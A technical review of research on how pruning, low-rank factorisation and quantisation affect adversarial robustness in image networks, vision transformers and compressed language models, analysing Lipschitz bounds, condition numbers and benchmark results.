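Removing whole filters lowered robust accuracy far more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters, robust accuracy was 34.7% if they removed the smallest ones and 38.0% if they used HYDRA. Halving the filters in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights, because each layer loses half of its inputs as well as half of its outputs. A network that kept a tenth of its weights, scattered through the layers, was therefore more robust than one that kept roughly a quarter of them in complete filters. Piras and colleagues found a similar difference, which fits the row bound but might also arise because removing individual weights allows a wider choice of what to delete.

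The choice of which weights to delete can greatly affect robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG16 trained only on clean images, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, and used attacked images to choose half of its weights for deletion. Robust accuracy rose to 43.5% without fine-tuning. Searching over which weights to keep is a form of training, so this result is little evidence of how deletion affects robustness without such a search. When the group trained small networks with 75% of the weights missing from the start, the networks kept 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy but only 74% of its robust accuracy.

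*Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) describes MAD, a method for choosing which weights to remove. MAD uses second derivatives to estimate how much the loss on attacked images would rise if several weights were removed together, so it accounts for weights that compensate for one another. It then removes the weights with the lowest estimated effect and continues adversarial training. With 90% of its weights removed this way, VGG16 was 45.1% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 39.7% when weights were removed at random.

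They also tested WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with 36.5 million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 52.7% before pruning. Removing 90% of the weights reduced this to 48.2% with magnitude pruning, 50.8% with HYDRA and 51.5% with MAD. Evidently, a large network pruned with HYDRA or MAD can lose nine-tenths of its weights and only one or two percentage points of accuracy under attack.

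### Condition numbers at 95% sparsity

*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) attributes the decline at extreme sparsity to a large increase in the condition number κ, though it accepts the earlier argument that sparsity limits the Lipschitz constant. The paper proposes a pruning method with a constraint meant to prevent the increase in κ. The table gives the paper's AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the weights removed.

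| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| HYDRA | 47.5% |
| MAD | 47.6% |
| Proposed method | 53.5% |
| Proposed method without the constraint | 45.6% |

Without the constraint, the method did worse than HYDRA and MAD, so the constraint accounts for the whole advantage. A gain of almost eight points is large for this benchmark, but it may not support the explanation.

The theory links the two quantities through the inequality

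L/(2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two classes' scores. For a linear layer, this follows from a simpler and stronger fact. The gap depends on the difference between two rows of W, and neither row can be longer than the spectral norm ‖W‖, so L is at most 2‖W‖. The left-hand side is therefore never above 1, and κ is never below 1. The inequality holds for every linear layer, whatever its condition number.

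A higher κ thus raises a limit that was already too high to matter. For example, a two-class layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) has a κ of 2, and L, the length of (1, −0.5), is 1.12. If the 0.5 shrinks to 0.001, κ rises to 1,000 but L falls to 1.00, although the inequality would allow 2,000.

Sparse matrices can also have a large κ for harmless reasons. If each weight in a 100-by-100 matrix has a 5% chance of surviving, there is a 45% chance that at least one row is empty. An empty row makes the smallest singular value zero, but it only disables a neuron. As with low-rank layers, κ is more informative about relative changes.

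The constraint does not act directly on κ either. It penalises the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm, log ‖W‖_F², whose gradient is 2W/‖W‖_F². Each step on this penalty multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below 1, which leaves κ unchanged. The rest of the training loss counteracts this shrinkage more in some directions than others, which could change κ indirectly, but ordinary weight decay has that effect too.

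The gain may therefore come from controlling the size of the weights, although with batch normalisation their size could matter only through its effect on training. This could be tested by pruning the same network with ordinary weight decay, tuned to give the same Frobenius norms. If robust accuracy also reached about 53%, the condition number would not be needed to explain the result.

The paper's evidence on how robustness changes with sparsity is also hard to interpret. Its discussion of the sparsity curve gives accuracies of 68.7% to 72.8% under PGD, while the main table gives 57.6%. This gap of more than 11 points is larger than the gain from the constraint, so the curve is weak evidence that conditioning starts to do harm at a particular sparsity.

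### A limit set by the number of parameters

Extreme pruning might also make networks fragile simply because they have too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. For n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters, the l2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

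√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. A constant of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, while about n are normally enough to fit the data. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws, and no function with a small Lipschitz constant varies much over typical inputs. This property, called isoperimetry, holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
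- The labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so it has partly memorised the noise.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change to them makes only a small change to the function.

The main idea of the proof takes three steps.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. Its values cluster around their average, so the chance that it matches noisy labels on all n examples is only about e^(−nd/L²).
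2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also prove a version of their lower bound for sparse models, in which the number of nonzero weights s replaces p. Choosing where to put the nonzero weights adds only a logarithmic term, so pruning a large network does not avoid the bound. Keeping 5% of the weights raises the lower bound by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and keeping 1% raises it tenfold.

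This matters only if the floor is close to the network's actual Lipschitz constant. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For WideResNet-28-10, √(nd/p) is about 2 with all the weights and about 9 with 5% of them, but these numbers leave out the theorem's constant factors. In a version of the theorem that states those factors, the floor for Gaussian inputs is at least 100 times lower, which puts it below 0.1 even for the pruned network. Trained networks probably have much larger Lipschitz constants.

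Real images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, compared with 784 pixels. If CIFAR-10 had fewer than about 36, the 1.8 million weights left after 95% pruning would exceed nd. Bubeck and Sellke call their own comparison with real data highly speculative. They expect smooth models to need 1 million to 10 million parameters on MNIST. In experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million.

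The VGG16 results suggest that parameter count was not the main limit on robustness in those networks. The network with half its filters removed was less robust than the one with 90% of its individual weights removed, even though it had more weights left. At 99% sparsity, the network pruned with HYDRA was also 17 points more robust than one trained from the start with the same number of weights. Under the theorem, the network with more weights has a lower floor, and two networks of equal size have almost the same floor, so something else must explain these differences.

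A sparse network can also avoid the limit by not memorising noise, which may be one reason moderate sparsity sometimes helps. Adversarially trained networks often do much better under attack on training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) found that introducing sparsity during training significantly reduced this gap while keeping robust accuracy competitive. *Does Order Matter* (2026) links the gap to noise by proving that a sufficiently smooth model that fits its training labels below the noise level must have a higher loss under small attacks on new data than on the training data.

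Other recent work has mostly widened the theorem's scope. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about how the inputs are distributed, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as classifiers with one score per class. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the law directly on pruned networks. Such a test would require pruning networks to different sizes, training them all to the same error on deliberately noisy labels, and checking whether their measured Lipschitz constants grow as 1/√s.

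## Pretrained image encoders reused for new tasks

Developers often start with a network already trained on a large image collection. They fine-tune the whole network on their own images, or freeze its encoder and train only a new last layer, called a head. If concentrated weights make an encoder vulnerable to adversarial examples, networks that reuse it may be vulnerable too. Barsbey and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and with transformers. Their theory does not cover the transformers' attention layers.

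### Fine-tuning two vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens through self-attention. A Swin Transformer limits self-attention to small windows of the image. Barsbey and colleagues took a ViT and a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned the ViT on CIFAR-10 and the Swin Transformer on SVHN. During fine-tuning, they used group lasso of increasing strength α to concentrate the weight in fewer neurons. They attacked the networks with AutoPGD at an l-infinity limit of 2/255.

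| α | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked | Swin, rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% | 0.517 |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% | 0.530 |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.726 |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.792 |

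The Swin result is clearer evidence than the ViT result because the penalised Swin lost only 1.4 points of clean accuracy but 30.1 points of robust accuracy. The ViT lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy and 27 points of robust accuracy. If the attack had kept succeeding on the same share of correctly classified images, the ViT's lower clean accuracy would have reduced its robust accuracy by only about 4 points. But the penalty may also have reduced the margins on the images that the ViT still classified correctly.

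Penalties up to α = 0.005 lowered robust accuracy by less than 3 points in either network, and the steep decline began at 0.01 in the ViT and 0.05 in the Swin Transformer. The weakest penalties may have barely changed the rows. But the rise in the Swin Transformer's loss under attack grew with each increase in α, which suggests a gradual effect that shows up clearly in accuracy only at stronger penalties. The ViT's values for 0.001 and 0.005 are slightly uncertain, because the published ratios of robust to clean accuracy match them only if two columns are swapped.

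A strong penalty also moves the weights far from their pretrained values, and losing what the network learned in pretraining might itself reduce robustness. Fine-tuning a network without the penalty until its weights have moved equally far would help separate the two explanations.

### A new head on a frozen encoder

For the second form of reuse, Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with row penalties of increasing strength. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear head, without the row penalty, to classify CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower for encoders that had become more compressible on CIFAR-100.

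The encoder's Lipschitz constant shows why a new head can inherit the weakness. Let g(x) be the encoder's output, L its l2 Lipschitz constant and wⱼ the head's weights for class j. Leaving out offsets, the margin certificate guarantees that a rival j cannot overtake the right class y as long as the perturbation is shorter than

(1/L) · (w_y − wⱼ)ᵀg(x)/‖w_y − wⱼ‖.

The last fraction is the distance from g(x) to the boundary between the two classes, measured in the encoder's output space. Training a new head can change this distance but not L.

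A classifier built on a sensitive encoder is likely, but not certain, to inherit that sensitivity. Suppose an encoder outputs 4x₁ and 0.5x₂, so its Lipschitz constant L is 4. If the head uses only the second output, the classifier's score has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per unit of weight, however sensitive the first output is. But the second output needs eight times the weight of the first for equal changes in x₁ and x₂ to affect the score equally, so training with weight decay favours the first output. If the encoder has only a few strong directions, the head also has little else to use.

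Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved a sharper version of this guarantee in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. It replaces L times the perturbation's length with the largest distance that an attack can move the given image's representation. They also proved that the average rise in loss under attack is at most a constant times the size of the head's weights times the average of these distances. The constant is 2 for cross-entropy loss, and the size of the weights is the length of the longest row in the head's weight matrix.

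They checked the second bound on two adversarially trained encoders, each with new heads for three image datasets. The table gives the rise in loss divided by both the constant and the size of the head. According to the bound, the average movement of the representation should exceed this value.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Scaled rise in loss | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
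| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 |

The bound held every time but was 12 to 55 times too large. It can still indicate large differences, since the two cases with by far the most movement also had by far the largest rises in loss. The same ImageNet encoder was about 19 times as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST as on Intel Image, a set of landscape and street photographs. A developer therefore cannot judge a reused encoder only by its robustness on the original images.

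Penalising the head's weights reduced the rise in loss in five of the six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But smaller weights also shrink the scores, so part of this reduction may not have protected any predictions.

### Class names in place of a trained head

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar outputs. It can classify images without a trained head, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose text vector makes the smallest angle with the image's vector.

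Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a version called ViT-B/32 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for 30 epochs with row penalties of different strengths. They then tested it on ImageNet, using several phrasings for each class. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five, so an attacker had to push that class out of the top five. This means the accuracies aren't comparable with those of the ViT and the Swin Transformer. As in those networks, a stronger penalty made the model more vulnerable.

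The argument about frozen encoders applies to CLIP with little change, because each text vector acts as one row of a linear head. CLIP compares the angles between image and text vectors, so lengthening every image vector changes no decision. An attack's effect depends on how far it moves the image vector relative to that vector's length. This is the same relative change that grew with the penalty in the one-layer MNIST network.

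This fine-tuning of CLIP did not use ImageNet labels, so the weakness was not specific to the task on which it appeared. A stronger penalty may also have made the encoder forget more about ImageNet's classes, which would itself lower accuracy under attack.

### Bounds for attention

Barsbey and colleagues' bounds assume fully connected ReLU networks. These bounds do not apply to transformers because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

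A layer with two tokens, each a single number, is enough to show this. Suppose the tokens are 0 and r, and all the layer's weights are 1. The first token's output is an average of the two tokens, weighted by a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each score is the first token multiplied by one of the two tokens. Since the first token is 0, both scores are 0, so each token gets a share of 1/2 and the output is r/2.

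If the first token changes from 0 to a small number t, the second token's share rises by about tr/4. That share multiplies r, so the output changes by about t(r²/4 + 1/2). With the same weights, the layer amplifies the change 1.5 times for r = 2 and 25.5 times for r = 10, and no constant bounds the amplification for every r.

A bound is possible near a given input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that for one attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel) the local constant is at most

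‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · m),

where all the norms are spectral norms. X holds the tokens, W_V produces the values that attention averages, A combines the two weight matrices that determine the scores, and P holds the attention shares. The number m measures how easily those shares can shift. It is 0 if every token puts all its attention on one token, and reaches its maximum of 1/2 if some token splits its attention equally between two. In the two-token example with r = 10, the bound is about 101, four times the true value.

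Concentrating the weights at a fixed Frobenius norm raises ‖W_V‖ and can raise ‖A‖, so part of the compressibility argument still applies. But a larger ‖A‖ also tends to produce larger scores, which often push nearly all of a token's attention onto one other token and lower m. The formula therefore doesn't show whether a more compressible attention layer is more sensitive.

Real inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, so the lack of a global Lipschitz constant matters less in practice. But Luo and colleagues note that a bound can grow with both the number of tokens and their size. Redesigning attention does not remove the dependence on inputs either. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer built to be Lipschitz, but the permitted step size of each attention layer still depends on the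 range of inputs.

Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was clearly tighter than earlier ones on a large ViT, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They then turned the bound into a training penalty called JaSMin, which lowers m. The table compares JaSMin with Specformer, an earlier method that penalises the largest singular values of the attention matrices. The network is a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the attacks have an l-infinity limit of 2/255.

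| Training | Clean | PGD, 4 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
| Specformer | 90.1% | 28.1% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin | 88.8% | 32.6% | 3.6% |

Specformer targets the quantity that spectral compressibility raises, but it hardly changed the average local Lipschitz constant, while JaSMin lowered it considerably. Large singular values in the attention matrices may therefore explain less of a transformer's fragility than large singular values in the weight matrices explain of a fully connected network's. A transformer also contains fully connected layers, where the original theory applies more directly, and the row penalty may have done its damage in those layers.

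The gap between the two attacks also affects how to interpret the earlier ViT and Swin results. AutoPGD is stronger than four steps of PGD, but the full AutoAttack might have reduced the unpenalised networks' robust accuracy below 38%. The decline in robust accuracy as the penalty grew is better evidence than the accuracy at any one penalty setting.

### Compressed vision transformers in other studies

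The low-rank ViT that Schotthöfer and colleagues trained on aerial photographs also lost robustness while its clean accuracy hardly changed. Under the Jitter attack at ε = 0.045, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 93.2% for the full-sized network. On CIFAR-10, the gap under the same attack was only about one point. This may be partly because the CIFAR-10 network kept about twice as large a share of its weights.

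*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pruned single weights, removing 20%, 40% and 60% of them from an adversarially trained ViT, compared with 80% to 99% from convolutional networks. In methods such as HYDRA, a slight change in the weights' importance scores can alter which weights survive. To address this, S2AP shifts the scores at each step in the direction that most raises the loss on attacked images, then updates them to lower the loss at that shifted point. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

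Neither group varied how much of a transformer's weight lies in a few neurons, so the only evidence for that effect still comes from Barsbey and colleagues.

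## Language models compressed by low-rank factorisation

Robust accuracy fell when Barsbey and colleagues concentrated the weights of vision transformers, but in the main published result on low-rank language models, factorised models usually lost less accuracy under attack than the originals (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2026, *Decomposed Trust*). However, Asante and colleagues compressed the models after training, which does not make a layer's strongest directions stronger. They also measured robustness by how much accuracy fell, and a model that starts with low accuracy cannot lose much.

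### Models, methods and altered texts

Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B with three methods: plain truncation of the singular values (SVD); FWSVD, which accounts for the importance of each weight; and BASEL, which uses semantic information to choose what to keep. They also compressed Qwen2.5 7B, for which they report only SVD.

The compression level k is the sum of the retained singular values as a percentage of the sum of all singular values. It equals 1 − ε in the earlier definition of compressibility with q = 1. A level of 50% is a severe cut: a square matrix whose singular values fall in a straight line from the largest to zero would keep only about 29% of its directions.

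The test compares accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, with accuracy on AdvGLUE++, which contains altered versions of the same kinds of text. Attack programs made the alterations by swapping words or characters while trying to preserve the meaning. In SST-2, the model decides whether a film review is positive. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

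| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, original | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| SVD, 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| SVD, 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| SVD, 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| FWSVD, 50% | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| BASEL, 50% | 13.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| SVD, 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| SVD, 50% | 0.015 | 0.020 | 2.3 |

Across all three methods and levels, 19 of the 27 LLaMA-2 results show a smaller drop than the original model's. The benefit depends on the task, appearing in all nine results on QQP, seven of nine on SST-2 and only three of nine on MNLI.

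It is also slightly unclear which model was the baseline, because the row for the original 13B model in the paper's privacy results repeats the figures given elsewhere for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. That version had drops of 25.8, 6.8 and 24.6 points. Compared with it, compression would appear to help in eight of nine cases on MNLI but only five of nine on QQP.

### Less accuracy to lose

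The drop is a model's accuracy on clean texts minus its accuracy on altered ones, so it cannot exceed the clean accuracy. A model that gets 90% of clean texts right and 60% of altered ones has a drop of 30 points. A model that guesses between two answers has a drop of about zero, because it gets about half of each set right.

Asante and colleagues do not give the compressed models' clean accuracies on these tasks, but some appear to have been low. Three of the 27 LLaMA-2 drops are negative, which could easily happen if the answers had little to do with the text. Qwen2.5's drop on QQP went from 63.4 points to almost zero. The compressed LLaMA-2 models also did badly when asked, without any attack, to judge whether an everyday action is wrong. The original model was right 52.9% of the time, and the SVD versions 41.9%, 12.8% and 5.0% as k fell from 70% to 30%. Guessing should give about half,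 so the heavily compressed models had probably stopped producing usable answers. When the prompt included worked examples, the two smallest SVD versions scored 56.7% and 53.4%, not much better than guessing.

At least one compressed model must have done better than this on the robustness tasks. FWSVD at 50% lost 30.2 points on SST-2, so its clean accuracy there was at least 30.2%.

The uncompressed models give firmer evidence that a small drop in accuracy under attack can accompany much lower accuracy on the altered texts. The average drop over the three tasks was 4.9 points for LLaMA-2 7B and 21.0 for the 13B model, which makes the smaller model look much more robust. But *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on the altered texts directly and found that the 7B model scored 34 points lower than the 13B model. If both studies prompted and scored the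 models in the same way, the 7B model's accuracy on the unaltered texts must have been about 50 points lower than the 13B model's.

*LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark for compressed language models, instead divides the compressed model's accuracy on its robustness tasks by the original's. Low clean accuracy no longer directly improves the score, but a model that guesses can still score well if the original's accuracy on the altered texts is below chance. A better comparison would use only texts whose unaltered versions both models classify correctly. A model that guesses would then get about half of the altered versions wrong.

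### A lower condition number with the same largest singular value

Asante and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to a lower condition number κ, the measure that Savostianova and colleagues used for low-rank image classifiers. κ is the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest, so it falls when the smallest values are removed. A layer with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 has κ = 100. Keeping the largest three lowers κ to 10, and keeping the largest two lowers it to 2.

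The largest singular value is 10 in all three cases, so the layer's worst-case stretch does not change. Truncation cannot reduce the worst-case relative change either. Let Wₖ be the layer W truncated to its k largest singular values, and let x be a clean input that Wₖ does not map to zero.

1. The worst perturbation of length δ lies along v₁. It changes the output by σ₁δ both before and after truncation.
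2. Truncation removes the parts of the clean output that came from the discarded directions, so ‖Wₖx‖ ≤ ‖Wx‖.
3. The worst-case relative change, σ₁δ/‖Wₖx‖, is therefore at least as large as it was before.

For example, a layer with singular values 10 and 1 maps an input with components 0.1 and 1 along the matching singular directions to the output (1, 1). A perturbation of length 0.01 can change this output by 0.1, or 7% of its length. After truncation to the larger singular value, the output is (1, 0) and the same perturbation changes it by 10%, even though the condition number κ has fallen from 10 to 1.

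Truncation could still help against particular attacks. If altered words mostly changed the text's representation along weak directions, while the text's meaning lay along strong ones, truncation would remove more of the attack than of the meaning. Asante and colleagues did not measure where the changes lie, which would be needed to test this. They also do not report condition numbers (κ) for the compressed layers. If a falling κ were the main cause, the drops should shrink steadily as k falls. They shrank steadily on all three tasks for Qwen2.5, but only on QQP for LLaMA-2 with SVD. On MNLI, the most compressed LLaMA-2 model had about twice the original's drop.

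These arguments hold exactly only for SVD, because the other two methods can change the largest singular value. The SVD result does not conflict with the theory of Barsbey and colleagues, which compares layers of the same overall size, because truncation reduces that size. In the straight-line example, keeping half of the sum of the singular values leaves about 65% of the squared Frobenius norm and the same spectral norm.

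### Why a swapped word is not a small perturbation

An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, but cannot do this to a word. A language model looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a table of vectors called embeddings, so swapping a token replaces its vector with another from the table.

The resulting change is usually large compared with those in image attacks. Suppose a text has 20 tokens whose embeddings each have an l2 norm of 1, and an attacker replaces one token with a related word whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original. The two embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, which is 22% of the whole input's norm of √20. For a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of about 0.5, the usual l2 limit of 0.5 is about 2% of the image's norm. A typing error can cause a further problem by splitting one word into several tokens, so that the original and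 altered inputs have different numbers of vectors.

The text attacker also has little control over the direction of the change. LLaMA-2 13B uses 5,120 numbers per token, so a random change has a typical cosine of 0.014 with a layer's most sensitive direction. The best of 1,000 random changes would have a cosine of about 0.05, while an l2 attacker could reach 1. Concentrating a layer's weight would therefore help the text attacker much less than the l2 attacker. But differences between words are not random, and training may well build strong directions to carry them, which could make the alignment much higher.

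A Lipschitz argument can still work in embedding space. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the right class's score and a rival's, in a region that contains both the original and the altered embeddings. If each of m swaps moves an embedding by a distance d, the total change has length d√m, and the rival cannot overtake as long as

K · d · √m < margin.

With a margin of 3 and K = 2, one swap is safe if d is below 1.5, and four are safe if d is below 0.75. The guarantee is useful mainly for words with very similar embeddings. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a related argument and notes that only a small fraction of token swaps have a negligible effect on the output. It also limits the argument mainly to changes that keep the tokenisation fairly stable.

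Another approach is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) studies guarantees against attacks that stay within a limited Levenshtein distance. If the score gap is 6 and one edit can change it by at most 2, an attacker needs at least three edits. But the number of edits does not predict the damage well. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing reduced the performance of even the largest models it tested by several percentage points, while paraphrases, which usually alter far more characters, did comparatively little harm.

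The jump between embeddings may explain which part of a model attacks affect most. Asante and colleagues estimated how much each type of layer influenced the loss on clean and altered texts. The embedding layer's influence changed most between the two in all eight LLaMA-2 models they ranked. None of those models was compressed, so the finding does not explain the effect of factorisation.

### Pruned and quantised models

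Studies of pruned language models have reached different conclusions about whether compression improves adversarial robustness. Hong and colleagues pruned three 13-billion-weight models (LLaMA-2, its chat version and Vicuna) using three methods, setting two weights to zero in each group of four neighbouring weights. Accuracy on AdvGLUE++ rose in seven of the nine cases, by up to 16.5 points, even though accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell by 13 to 26 points in all nine.

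A higher score under attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a smaller drop in accuracy, but damage to the model can also raise the score. Attack programs wrote the altered texts in AdvGLUE++ to fool Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. If a similar model gets only 40% of them right on a two-way task, replacing its answers with random guesses would raise its score to 50%.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, found the opposite with newer models. They pruned Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in six ways, and all 18 versions had lower robustness scores than the originals. Llama-3.1's score fell from 71.6% to between 47.3% and 61.0%. The score covers unfamiliar kinds of input as well as altered texts, so part of the decline may reflect a general loss of ability.

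The studies agree more on quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, accuracy on AdvGLUE++ changed by at most 0.3 points in the models Hong and colleagues tested. At 4 bits, Lin and colleagues found that the quantised Qwen2.5-7B scored about one point higher than the original, though some smaller models lost five to nine points. Small rounding errors barely change a layer's largest singular value or its overall size, so the theory does not predict a large effect at 8 bits.

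In the AdvGLUE++ tests, the researchers used existing altered texts instead of attacking each compressed model directly, much as Schotthöfer and colleagues tested low-rank classifiers on images made for a full-sized network. Such tests can greatly understate how vulnerable a model is to direct attack. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) studied language models that search document collections by comparing embeddings. They tested attacks that plant passages written to rank highly in the search results. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, these attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against a small Qwen3 model on one dataset. Passages written for one model succeeded against another less than 1% of the time.

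### Spectral norms and robustness in search models

No study of compressed language models seems to have measured spectral norms or local Lipschitz constants alongside robustness. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who studied uncompressed search models. They averaged the spectral norms of the main attention and feed-forward matrices over each model's layers, then compared this average with how much search quality fell when queries contained errors or different wording.

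The researchers found no statistically significant correlation. For misspelled queries, the correlations on three datasets were 0.35, 0.47 and 0.21. These are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence because the group of models was small. For planted passages, the correlations were 0.01, 0.39 and −0.04. The researchers suggest that discrete inputs, skip connections and layer normalisation (which rescales each token's vector) may stop the norms of single layers from predicting robustness.

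The result is evidence against using the average spectral norm as a quick test of a language model's robustness. It is weaker evidence against the compressibility theory, because the models differed in many other ways and the comparison did not control for the Frobenius norm. Averaging over layers also ignores whether the strong directions of different layers align. A comparison with continuous inputs and equal clean accuracy can give a different result. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers with 45% clean accuracy and Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under larger l2 attacks.

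Concentration in the embeddings predicted fragility much better than the spectral norm. Li and colleagues measured concentration as the average cosine between pairs of document embeddings, which is high when the embeddings point in similar directions. This average correlated with the damage from misspellings at 0.92 on one dataset and 0.91 on another, and with the damage from synonyms at 0.85 and 0.97. But when the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to spread out its embeddings, the average cosine on one dataset fell from 0.801 to 0.139 without a consistent gain in robustness.
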